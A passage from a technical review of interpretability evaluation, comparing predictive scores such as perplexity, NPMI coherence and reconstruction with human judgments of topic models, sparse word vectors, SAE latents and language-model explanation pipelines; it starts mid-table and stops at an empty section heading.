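| New York Times, 150 | 1,405 | 1,403 | 1,392 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | 1,855 | 1,869 | 1,878 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | 1,742 | 1,700 | 1,763 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | 1,680 | 1,615 | 1,695 |

CTM predicted held-out text well but did poorly on the tasks with human judges. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, for example, CTM beat LDA by about 4% when compared on perplexity. On word intrusion, however, LDA had the highest precision in most cases and CTM fared worst overall. On topic intrusion, LDA and pLSI generally did better than CTM. Chang and colleagues also plotted model precision against held-out likelihood and found that, for each kind of model, precision tended to fall as likelihood rose.

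### How far the result goes

The table only partly supports the first half of the usual summary, which is that CTM predicted best and people liked it least. CTM had the lowest perplexity in three of the six rows. It came first in five of the six on a second measure of prediction, which ranks the whole vocabulary by predicted probability and averages the ranks of the words that actually occur. On the New York Times articles with 150 topics, CTM and LDA were almost level, and pLSI had the lowest perplexity.

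The downward trend lines are weaker evidence than they look, because each runs through only three points (50, 100 and 150 topics), and in all six cases perplexity also improved each time the number of topics went up. A downward slope could therefore mean that better prediction hurts readability, or that people find finer topics harder to recognize, whatever the perplexity. Chang and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation. For topic intrusion, the scores of LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics, and only CTM showed a negative relation with likelihood.

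The intrusion test also poses a problem for CTM in particular. If a model has one topic about hospitals and a related one about medicines, the intruder for the first may come from the second, and people will struggle to find it even though both topics make sense. Chang and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for CTM's low precision. Precision was also somewhat lower when the displayed words had many dictionary senses (correlation −0.235).

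With only eight answers per topic, the scores are too noisy to rank individual topics with any confidence. If three in four people would find a topic's intruder, the score from eight people has a standard error of about 0.15. This error matters less when comparing whole models, because it averages out over many topics. The bigger limitation for that comparison is that the study included only three kinds of model and two collections.

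Over the whole range of perplexity, a much lower score does come with better topics. A model that gave all 8,269 words in the New York Times vocabulary the same probability in every topic would have a perplexity of 8,269, and its topics would be meaningless. The nine real models on that collection all had perplexities between 1,392 and 1,538, so the study covers only a narrow band of competent models. Within that band, lower perplexity was no evidence of more readable topics, and the model with the lower perplexity was sometimes the less readable one. The paper's abstract makes a similarly careful claim, but its discussion section describes better perplexity and readability as negatively correlated without qualification.

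Chang and colleagues ended by suggesting that someone build a computational substitute for the human judges. Topic modelers did so with the coherence scores, but these did not always match human judgments.

### Word intrusion on sparse word vectors

The intrusion test soon spread to word vectors, which represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. In the two best-known sets, GloVe and word2vec, a single position in the list rarely means anything to a reader. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues factorized a table of how often words occur together to make sparse vectors without negative numbers, and tested them with word intrusion. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) applied a sparse autoencoder to already trained GloVe and word2vec vectors, several years before SAEs became popular for language models.

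SPINE turns each vector of 300 numbers into 1,000 latents with strengths between 0 and 1. Its loss adds two sparsity terms to the squared reconstruction error. One penalizes a latent whose average strength over all words exceeds a target of 0.15. The other adds z(1 − z) for each strength z. This term is zero when z is 0 or 1 and highest when z is 0.5, so training pushes each strength toward 0 or 1.

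For the human test, Subramanian and colleagues showed workers the four words on which a latent was strongest and an intruder, so random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. They tested 300 latents or original positions from each of six sets of vectors. Three workers answered each question, giving 5,400 answers, and the majority answer counted. The comparison included an older sparse coding method, SPOWV, also with 1,000 dimensions. The table gives the percentage of intruders found.

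| Vectors | Based on GloVe | Based on word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.97 | 26.08 |
| SPOWV | 28.18 | 41.75 |
| SPINE | 68.35 | 74.83 |

These differences are large. The workers also agreed more often on SPINE, with all three giving the same answer on nearly half of its questions, compared with about a fifth for the original vectors.

Like raw activations, the original vectors reconstruct themselves perfectly, yet people found their intruders barely more often than by guessing. SPINE offers only indirect evidence about differences among sparse dictionaries. Subramanian and colleagues tuned their settings with an automated coherence score borrowed from topic modeling. High coherence came with high reconstruction error and poor performance on practical tasks, so they set a maximum error and chose the most coherent setting below it. When they replaced their two sparsity terms with an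 ordinary L1 penalty, coherence was lower at the same limit on reconstruction error. Both observations suggest that reconstruction and readability can diverge among sparse dictionaries, but they rest on the automated score, since the workers saw only the final version.

Subramanian and colleagues also noticed that more readable latents are easy to get if nothing else matters. With 2,000 or more latents, coherence and interpretability improved further, but performance on practical tasks fell severely. Even at 1,000 latents, the more readable vectors were not always more useful. Among the word2vec-based vectors, SPOWV beat SPINE on five of seven tasks, including sentiment analysis and word similarity, although people had found far fewer of its intruders.

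Word intrusion is still common in this area. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto evaluation of interpretability and uses it to compare SPINE with a newer method on 200 sampled dimensions.

### Ratings of SAE latents

In human studies of SAEs for language models, raters have usually judged directly whether a latent makes sense. Unlike answers in an intrusion test, these judgments can't be checked against a correct answer. A rater who is good at inventing explanations will find more latents interpretable.

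In an early rating of this kind, from 2023, one of the researchers scored 162 latents and neurons from a one-layer language model without knowing which were which. For each, the researcher looked at examples from several ranges of activation strength, 412 ranges in total, because a unit can look consistent on its strongest examples but respond to unrelated things at lower strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher could not form any hypothesis about it. The median range of a latent scored 12, and the team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. This is strong evidence that latents are easier to read than neurons, even with only one rater. It doesn't help with choosing between SAEs, because it again compares a sparse description with the activation itself.

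Comparisons between SAEs came in 2024, when Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced Gated SAEs. They showed that Gated SAEs often need only half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for the same loss recovered, then tested whether people also found the latents easier to understand. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, half of them from each type of SAE. The raters did not know which type a latent came from and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", scored as 2, 1 and 0. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated latents are at least comparable to ReLU latents, but could not say whether they are better.

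The better reconstruction may have improved readability slightly or not at all, and the sample is too small to show which. The researchers compared latents from the same model, layer and part of the network, judged by the same rater, but they do not list L0 among the matched properties. Raters also paid particular attention to each latent's strongest examples, where units had tended to look most interpretable in the 2023 rating.

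In their study of JumpReLU SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed raters examples from the full range of activation strengths. The study used 81 Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 20, 75 and 150. Each of five raters judged one latent from every SAE, for 405 ratings in total. The three designs received similar ratings, although JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at equal L0.

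A ranking by reconstruction would therefore have suggested a difference that the raters did not see. But the raters could easily have missed a real difference, because each design had only 135 ratings. If raters find about half of the latents interpretable, the difference between two designs has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A random sample also misses rare problems. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and earlier work had found such latents less interpretable in some cases. They make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary, so 135 random latents would probably include none, but they appear often among the active latents when someone examines a real text.

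None of these studies plotted human ratings against reconstruction scores across many dictionaries, the way Chang and colleagues plotted them against likelihood for topic models, probably mainly because it would take so many ratings. If about half the latents are interpretable, a researcher would need roughly 390 rated latents from each of two dictionaries to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in that share. The JumpReLU study had five per dictionary. In the same paper, a language model scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, and automated judges of this kind have since become much more common than human raters.

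### Concept annotations in place of raters

Studies can also use human judgments recorded in existing labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used two collections of labeled photographs instead of asking new raters to judge latents. CUB contains photographs of birds with 312 annotated attributes, such as bill shape, and COCO contains everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labeled object. The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on image vectors from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. All designs except JumpReLU had 32 active latents per image, either exactly or on average.

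Their first score measures how well latents match the labels. The researchers treat each latent as on or off and look for a few latents, usually at most three, that together predict an attribute. They pick the latent that best matches the attribute, set aside the images on which it fires, and pick the best latent for the remaining images. They repeat this until another latent no longer improves the F1 score. A large dictionary will match some labels by luck, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE.

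A latent may match a label only because the attribute tends to occur with something else. For the label "sports ball", the four images with the strongest response from one latent all showed tennis scenes, and one of them contained no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect. On a bird it might change a solid breast to a spotted one, and in a scene it removed an object. After automatic and manual checks they kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The second score is

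TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in whether the latents matched to the added attribute are on, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. If the latents for the added attribute switch on in half of the pairs and those for the removed attribute switch off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. For the scenes, the score counts only the removal. The score was close to zero for an untrained SAE, whereas some older measures hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

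Klotz and colleagues report how reconstruction and both scores change with dictionary size, though they did not correlate reconstruction with either score. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on COCO with CLIP, reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, but the TAPAScore rose only until about 512 to 1,024 latents and then declined. Since the number of active latents stayed the same, the usual sparsity-fidelity comparison would have ranked the larger dictionaries higher, even though their latents responded less reliably to the edits.

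The pattern did not hold everywhere. With Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, both reconstruction and the TAPAScore improved up to 2,048 latents. On CUB, which is much less varied, larger BatchTopK dictionaries reconstructed unseen images worse, probably because of overfitting. Their concept scores also fell beyond 512 latents, so ranking them by reconstruction would have been reasonable there. With DINOv2 instead of CLIP, the decline on COCO was only mild. As with perplexity, the relation between the predictive score and the human standard depended on the data and the model.

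Labels are a narrower standard than a rater's judgment, because a latent gets no credit for a clear concept that nobody annotated. It also loses credit when the labels are wrong or draw fine distinctions. For "orange upperparts", three of the four most strongly activating images showed orange birds that were labeled negative because the orange was on their undersides. Larger dictionaries may be penalized more, since they can split a concept more finely than the labels do. But allowing more than three latents per attribute hardly improved the match with the labels, so splitting is probably not the whole reason for the decline on COCO.

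## Tests of automated coherence against human judgment

After the study by Chang and colleagues, topic modelers mostly replaced perplexity with automated coherence, which uses word counts to estimate how well a topic's top words belong together. (The coherence μ of sparse recovery is a different quantity that measures overlap between directions.) Automated coherence matched human judgments well when researchers first tested it on LDA topics. About a decade later, researchers found a much weaker match on newer topic models, which the first tests had not included.

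### Normalized pointwise mutual information

The most common coherence score is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It needs a reference corpus, a large body of text such as Wikipedia. The researcher slides a window, usually ten words wide, along the text and records the share of windows that contain each word and the share that contain both words of a pair. For two words,

NPMI(w₁, w₂) = log [P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) P(w₂))] / −log P(w₁, w₂)

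The numerator, known as PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The denominator is the highest PMI possible for a pair with that rate of co-occurrence, so NPMI is at most 1. It is 0 for independent words and approaches −1 for words that never occur together. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words, or 45 pairs for ten words.

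One invented pair could be "hospital" and "doctor", which both appear in many other contexts. Another could be two technical terms from the study of fungi.

| | Common pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each word | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of both together | 0.001 | 0.00008 |
| Ratio to chance | 10 | 8,000 |
| Log of the ratio | 2.30 | 8.99 |
| −log of the joint probability | 6.91 | 9.43 |
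| NPMI | 0.33 | 0.95 |

Much of the gap comes from overlap. A window containing one of the common words has a 10% chance of containing the other, compared with 80% for the rare words. But rarity also raises the score by itself. If the rare words overlapped in only 10% of cases, their NPMI would still be 0.60, almost twice that of the common pair. Two words that always appear together score exactly 1 however common they are, but in real text such words are nearly always rare, so the highest scores go to rare pairs, even if a reader has never seen the words.

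### The original validations

Newman, Lau and colleagues (*Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, 2010) compared several ways to predict how people would rate a topic. They fitted LDA to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books, and people rated the top words of each topic on a three-point scale. Everyone gave the top rating to a news topic with "space", "moon", "nasa" and "mars", and the lowest to one with "dog", "moment", "hand" and "love". Unnormalized PMI, computed from two million Wikipedia articles, had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the ratings of the news topics. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.79 on the same measure, so PMI did about as well as another person would have. A score from Google search results reached 0.80, while the best score from WordNet, a database of word meanings, reached 0.38.

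Mimno and colleagues (2011) built a score for specialized text from how often words occur in the same document, and checked it against expert judgments of 148 topics. Lau and colleagues (2014) found that NPMI and some related scores correlated with both ratings and word intrusion, especially when averaged over all of a model's topics. Röder and colleagues (2015) compared many variants on ratings from earlier studies, with up to 900 topics in one set. Their preferred score, C_V, is less direct than NPMI because it can count two words as related when they tend to occur with the same other words. It lists each top word's NPMI values with all the top words, adds the lists together, and averages the cosine similarity between each word's list and the total.

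These validations were reasonable, but they covered a fairly narrow range of conditions. The topics came from LDA and similar classical models, and most of the text was news, books or encyclopedia articles, though Mimno used medical abstracts. Newman and colleagues chose their two collections because they expected the topics to vary more in quality than usual. That variation makes a high correlation easier to get, since a score only has to separate clear topics from nonsense.

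### Neural topic models

By 2021 most new topic models were neural. These models learn topics by gradient descent, often using word vectors, and their developers reported higher NPMI than LDA as evidence of better topics. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues surveyed forty papers on neural topic models in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021). They found none with a systematic human evaluation, so they ran one.

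Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models. The Dirichlet variational autoencoder (D-VAE) resembles LDA but does not require each topic to be a probability distribution over words. The embedded topic model (ETM) uses word vectors. They fitted all three to about 28,500 Wikipedia articles and 273,100 New York Times articles. For each kind of model, they tried 164 randomly chosen settings, dropped models with highly redundant topics and kept the setting with the highest NPMI. This gave fifty topics per model and collection, or 300 in total.

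People recruited online then did one of two tasks. In the rating task they saw a topic's ten top words and rated them "not very related", "somewhat related" or "very related", scored from 1 to 3. In the intrusion task they saw five of the ten words and an intruder. In both tasks they also said whether they knew the words. Simulations had shown that detecting realistic differences between models required at least fifteen people per topic for the rating task and about twenty-five for the intrusion task. Chang and colleagues had used eight per topic, and Lau and colleagues had relied on the answers collected by Chang and colleagues.

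D-VAE had by far the highest NPMI, and LDA was a clear second. Human judgments did not consistently match this ranking, since D-VAE did better on intrusion but LDA did better on ratings. The human scores were much closer together than the automated ones. Average ratings ranged from 2.5 to 2.8, and people found 70% to 80% of the intruders.

The table gives the rank correlations between the automated scores and the human ones for individual topics. "Times" stands for the New York Times.

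| Score and reference corpus | Intrusion, Times topics | Intrusion, Wikipedia topics | Rating, Times topics | Rating, Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI, Wikipedia | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| NPMI, Times | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| C_V, Wikipedia | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| C_V, Times | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, so coherence carries some information about readability, but they are far below the 0.78 found in 2010. Careless raters don't explain the drop, because one person's answers correlated 0.75 with the average of everyone else's. Part of it probably comes from a narrower range of topic quality, since Hoyle and colleagues had tuned every model for high NPMI and people found most of the topics fairly good. Developers who compare a new model with a strong older one also face a narrow range, so the lower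 correlations are more relevant to them.

Hoyle and colleagues also estimated how often a higher automated score would mislead a developer, which a correlation does not show. They took the 150 topics from one collection, drew two separate sets of fifty at random and treated them as the output of two models. They counted a false discovery whenever one set had a significantly higher automated score but people's answers did not favor it by a meaningful margin. After 1,000 repetitions, between 31% and 48% of the differences in NPMI were false discoveries, depending on the task and corpora. For C_V the range was 19% to 45%. Many differences that people saw also did not show up in NPMI. These rates apply to random sets from a single pool, and they could be lower for models that differ more.

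### Rare words and unusual documents

Automated scores and human judgments disagree partly because of how rare words affect NPMI. People said they knew the words in LDA and ETM topics more than 90% of the time, but those in D-VAE topics only about 70% of the time. Across topics, familiarity correlated with the automated scores at −0.29. One D-VAE topic, made up of "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae", had an NPMI of 0.456, while the highest for any LDA topic on the same collection was 0.394. People who knew the terms rated the D-VAE topic 2.6 on average, and the others rated it 2.1.

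Some of the low ratings therefore understate the coherence of D-VAE's topics, since a mycologist would find this one clear. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE improved on both tasks, and the correlation between Wikipedia NPMI and ratings of the Times topics rose from 0.48 to 0.59. But the best automated score still had a false discovery rate of about one in six, so unfamiliar words explain only part of the problem.

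Hoyle and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to distrust NPMI for neural models. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that common word vectors amount to a compressed table of PMI values. A topic model that uses such vectors already has much of the information behind the score, so it could produce topics that score well without describing the collection any better.

NPMI can be too high or too low for individual topics. A D-VAE topic of abbreviations from company earnings tables, such as "6mo", "otc", "rev" and "qtr", had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average human rating of only 1.60. A topic with "city", "mayor", "officials", "county" and "governor" had an NPMI of 0.09, although people rated it 2.53 and all of them found the intruder. Related words get a low NPMI if they rarely occur within ten words of each other.

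People did poorly on the intrusion test for two topics that were coherent. An LDA topic from the New York Times contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed", "kitchen" and "broker", and a D-VAE topic contained "condolences", "mourns", "board_of_directors" and "heartfelt". The words come from real estate listings and paid death notices, which the newspaper printed regularly. Only 23% of people found the intruder in each topic, when guessing would have given about 17%. Both topics had fairly high NPMI, at 0.30 and 0.38, because their words do occur together in this newspaper. Anyone who knew the collection would have recognized both topics, but the intrusion test shows people only the words. The death notices were also rated highly, at 2.60 on average, even though few people found the intruder.

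### Political tweets

Most people who use topic models outside computer science look at a topic's words, read some of its documents and write a label. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, tested coherence against this procedure on tweets about Australian politics. The tweets are short and full of slang. They compared LDA with MetaLDA, a version for short texts that uses word vectors. Four experts, chosen to cover the political spectrum, each read 780 lists of top words and labeled each one they could make sense of.

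Neither the number of experts who could label a topic nor their agreement on the label correlated significantly with any coherence score. One LDA topic, "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron", had the ninth-highest NPMI of sixty, but the experts could not label it. Its score was probably high because color words often occur together in general text, whatever the subject. Another topic, with "law", "power", "gun", "control" and "legislation", had the obvious label "gun control", but its tweets were about a law on foreign interference.

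The choice of score also changed which model looked best. NPMI was highest with 60 topics when computed from Wikipedia counts, but with 10 when computed from Australian news counts. C_V was highest with 50 topics for LDA and 200 for MetaLDA. LDA had the higher NPMI averaged over all topics, but MetaLDA had the higher NPMI averaged over only the best half, so a researcher could favor either model by choosing how to average.

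The study covers only two models and one online forum, and counting how many of four experts could write a label is a coarse measure. It also found one strong positive correlation, 0.825, between NPMI with Australian news counts and how well the label for a topic's words matched the label for its tweets. But this result was for the most coherent quarter of LDA topics, only fifteen of the sixty, and Doogan and Buntine tested many such combinations.

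The gun control example shows a more basic limit of coherence scores. They rate only a topic's list of words, not whether the model has assigned the right topic to a document or to a word in it. *Automatic Evaluation of Local Topic Quality* (2019) compared coherence with how often people chose the same topic as the model for a given word in a text. Coherence explained 49% of the variance in this agreement for Amazon reviews, 45% for newsgroup posts and 38% for New York Times articles. A simple measure of how often the assigned topic switches from one word to the next came closest to people's judgments.

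### The case for coherence scores

Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Large-Scale Correlation Analysis of Automated Metrics for Topic Models*, suspected that the mixed results came from the particular topics and corpora in each study. They drew sets of ten words directly from co-occurrence counts instead of using topic models. Some sets had high NPMI, some had middling or low NPMI, and some were random. Forty participants, in eight groups of five, judged 800 of these sets, with five people judging each set. They sorted the ten words into clusters that belonged together, which gives more detail than rating the set or picking out a single intruder.

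When NPMI was computed from Wikipedia counts, its average rank correlation with the share of word pairs that people grouped together was 0.62. Two other ways of summarizing the groups gave almost the same result. The correlation was 0.43 when the counts came from medical articles and 0.30 when they came from scientific abstracts, even though most participants had a scientific background. Lim and Lauw concluded that coherence scores still work and that Wikipedia is the best reference corpus. Hoyle and colleagues had also found that Wikipedia counts worked best for topics from the New York Times, but Lau and colleagues had recommended text from the same source as the topics.

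Lim and Lauw also found a technical fault that could explain some of the earlier disagreement between scores. If two words never occur together, NPMI requires the logarithm of zero, so software adds a tiny number, such as 10⁻¹², to the joint probability. This gives the pair a large negative NPMI, which is sensible for NPMI itself but can badly distort C_V. For example, if ten words each occur in 1% of windows and never occur together, each has an NPMI of 1 with itself and about −0.67 with the other nine. Because the ten words have similar lists of NPMI values, their C_V is 0.71, higher than the 0.58 for a topic whose pairs all have a weakly positive NPMI of 0.1. Setting NPMI to zero for pairs that never occur together corrects this, lowering the C_V of the unrelated words to 0.32.

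Until September 2022, the widely used package Palmetto made matters worse by squaring the NPMI values first, which made large negative values positive. With this setting, C_V correlated with NPMI at −0.59 in Lim and Lauw's data. Without the added number, the correlation was 0.94. Doogan and Buntine used Palmetto in 2021, so the fault may have affected their C_V results, but it does not explain their NPMI results.

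This defense is compatible with the results of Hoyle and colleagues because the two studies tested different ranges. Lim and Lauw's word sets ranged from random words to tight clusters, and their human study used only words among the 20,000 most frequent in American English, which excludes most of the jargon in D-VAE topics. Their study shows that a set with an NPMI of 0.3 is likely to make more sense than one near zero. Choosing between two tuned models requires finer comparisons, such as between topics at 0.45 and 0.39, and the study doesn't show that the higher-scoring topic is better in those cases.

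A validation thus supports a score only for the range of values, the kind of model, the text and the readers that it covered. New methods are the most likely to fall outside these conditions, because they work differently and their developers often tune them for the score. Hoyle and colleagues mention an earlier neural model whose NPMI was well above the values in Lau's validation, so nobody had checked whether people preferred topics in that range. Likewise, if researchers had validated a score for dictionary latents on ReLU SAEs, they would need to check it again before using it to rank Matryoshka SAEs.

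### Topic word mixing

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, tested C_V on a specialized collection of 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals. The annotators were ten philosophy students who knew the field. The study compared six kinds of topic model, each at roughly 10, 25 and 50 topics.

Top2Vec, which chooses a topic's words by their closeness to it in a learned vector space, had the highest C_V at every size, between 0.72 and 0.80, but the lowest average accuracy on word intrusion, at 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_V, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the best result on intrusion, at 90%. This fits the theory about word vectors fairly well, because BERTopic also uses a neural network to group documents but picks the words for each topic from word counts.

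Intruders were easier to find in some models' topics than in others. People found an intruder slightly less often when it was close in meaning to the topic's words (correlation −0.145), and BERTopic and Top2Vec seem to have had easier intruders than some of the other models. Correcting for this lowered BERTopic's score by only 1.35 percentage points and left the order of the models unchanged. A bigger concern is that Prouteau and colleagues computed C_V from the philosophy articles, whereas Lim and Lauw recommend Wikipedia. The study is therefore stronger evidence against C_V computed from a specialized corpus than against coherence scores in general. Each task also had five annotators, so the margins of error for individual models were wide.

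Word intrusion also doesn't detect repeated topics, so a model could produce fifty nearly identical ones and still pass. Researchers usually check for this with topic diversity, the number of different top words divided by the total number of top words. If ten topics have ten top words each and 90 of the 100 words are different, diversity is 0.9. Prouteau and colleagues designed a human counterpart, the topic word mixing test, in which a person sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the time, they are the top eight words of a single topic. Otherwise, they are the top four words from each of two topics that are close in meaning. To make the task easier, four of the words are in bold, and in a mixed set these all come from the same topic.

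Top2Vec came first on this test, with an F1 score of 0.80 and nearly perfect diversity. Diversity matched the human scores less closely among the other models, and one clustering method beat a variant of itself on the human test despite having lower diversity. Annotators also agreed much less than on intrusion (a kappa of 0.27 against 0.69, where 0 means no more agreement than chance), partly because the test deliberately pairs similar topics. The test also partly measures coherence, because a person needs to see that four words belong together before noticing that the other four don't. Together, the two human tests still show that a model can have clearly separate topics that are hard to read, which neither test would have shown alone.

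### Language models as judges of topics

A language model can take the same tests as people. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 300 topics from Hoyle and colleagues, with instructions similar to those the human participants received. The last column of the table estimates how well one group of people would have predicted another group's judgments.

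| Task, both collections | NPMI | C_V | ChatGPT | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Intrusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT's ratings agreed with human ratings clearly better than either coherence score did, and not much less than people agreed with each other. This is a strong result because Stammbach and colleagues used the best versions of NPMI and C_V that Hoyle and colleagues had found. On the intrusion task, ChatGPT agreed with people no better than word counts did, even though it found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%. ChatGPT and the people had trouble with different topics, so the similar averages alone would have wrongly suggested that they agreed.

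A language model also probably recognizes the fungus terms that many of the participants did not know. This may make it a better judge of topics meant for mycologists, but a general reader would find a fungus topic less clear than the model rates it.

Stammbach and colleagues then tried to use ChatGPT to choose the number of topics. They fitted LDA with between 20 and 400 topics to Wikipedia articles and to summaries of bills from the US Congress. People had already sorted both collections into categories, so the researchers could measure how well each model's grouping of documents matched the human one. ChatGPT's ratings of the word lists did not track this match. For the bills, which had 21 human categories, choosing by the ratings would have given 100 topics.

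Another method, based on a proposal by Doogan and Buntine, worked better. ChatGPT labeled the ten most typical documents of a topic, and the topic scored well if most of them received the same label. For the bills, this method gave 20 as the best number of topics, as did the comparison with the human categories. That result alone would be weak evidence, because Stammbach and colleagues had used the bills to develop their instructions to ChatGPT, but the document labels also tracked the human categories on Wikipedia. The instructions included examples of those categories and said whether the labels should be broad or narrow, which probably helped. Researchers could supply the same information if they had a clear question, but not if they were exploring an unfamiliar collection.

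Tan (2025) later extended the approach by comparing eight language models as judges and adding a collection of social media posts. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, by Yang, Zhao and colleagues, also extended it, proposing a score that uses a language model to evaluate topics and the representation of documents together. This score could detect cases like the gun control topic, where the words make sense but do not match the documents.

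## Language models as judges of latents

A person or a language model can judge a topic directly from its short list of top words, but a latent has only a record of the texts on which it fires, which may number in the thousands. Researchers therefore usually have one language model, the explainer, describe what the latent responds to, and another, the judge, use the description to predict where the latent fires in new texts. The accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score. This score is practical to compute for whole dictionaries, but it depends on the description and the test texts as well as on the latent.

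### From activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure for neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe it plainly in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and found the five that activated each neuron most strongly. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activation at every token, and it wrote a short description. In the simulation step, they gave GPT-4 only the description and some new excerpts, and it predicted the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. OpenAI's shorter announcement of the same title reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that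 the vast majority scored poorly.

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline for SAEs around two simpler tests. They recorded where each latent fired in 10 million tokens of text, then had the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, describe the latent from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the firing tokens marked. In the detection test, the judge uses the description to predict whether the latent fires anywhere in a new excerpt. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the judge predicts whether the marks are correct. With Llama as the judge and 100 excerpts per latent, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

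### One latent, several scores

A hypothetical latent fires strongly on string instruments, less strongly on other instruments, and weakly on words such as "concerto". An explainer might label it "names of string instruments" if given only the excerpts where it fires most strongly, but "words about classical music" if given excerpts from its full range of activation strengths.

Suppose the latent's activation strengths on the words of "the cello played softly at dusk" are 0, 9, 3, 0, 0 and 0. A judge given the first description predicts 10 for "cello" and 0 for everything else. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is 0.94, even though the judge missed the weaker activation on "played".

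Suppose a detection test has 100 excerpts on which the latent fires, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 on which it does not. Sensitivity is the share of firing excerpts that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of the other excerpts that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and guessing gives 0.5.

| | "Names of string instruments" | "Words about classical music" |
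|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Balanced accuracy, strongest tenth only | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The last row assumes that the judge accepts all ten strongest excerpts with either description. The latent is the same in every cell, but its score ranges from 0.78 to 0.99, and which description scores higher depends on the excerpts in the test.

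Balanced accuracy also overstates how well the description would work on ordinary text. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical latent fires on less than 0.01% of contexts. If this latent fires on one excerpt in 10,000, it would fire on only about one in 650 of the excerpts that match the broad description, compared with one in 350 for the narrow description. Someone searching a large collection for excerpts that activate the latent would therefore get fewer false alarms with the narrow description, even though it has the lower score.

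### Good latents with bad descriptions

A low score may mean that the latent is hard to understand or that the explainer described it badly. Lee and colleagues changed only how they presented the excerpts to the explainer. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the average simulation score rose from 0.172 to 0.212, and the average human rating of the descriptions rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, the presentation made no significant difference, so better explainers may reduce this problem. But better explainers can't remove the problem for latents that are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation. It doesn't activate on any simple pattern in the input, and its detection score was only 0.6.

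In a study of more than 500 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the excerpts where a latent fired most strongly were better at ruling out texts on which it did not fire, but missed more of the texts on which it did, especially at low strengths. A test with only the strongest excerpts would not have revealed this. However, if the excerpts are sampled from all strengths, the explainer may write a description too vague to be useful.

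False alarms are harder to detect than missed cases. A July 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but random excerpts rarely reveal this because they rarely contain "stop". A proper test needs excerpts that fit the description but do not make the latent fire.

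*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The researchers wrote new sentences with words that fit each description, and searched a large corpus for other words that made the neuron fire. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the words that fit its description, and the description covered 50% of the words on which it fired. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these high-scoring neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. Neurons are generally harder to describe than latents, but the weakness is in the scoring method and applies to both.

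### Shortcuts and unstable scores
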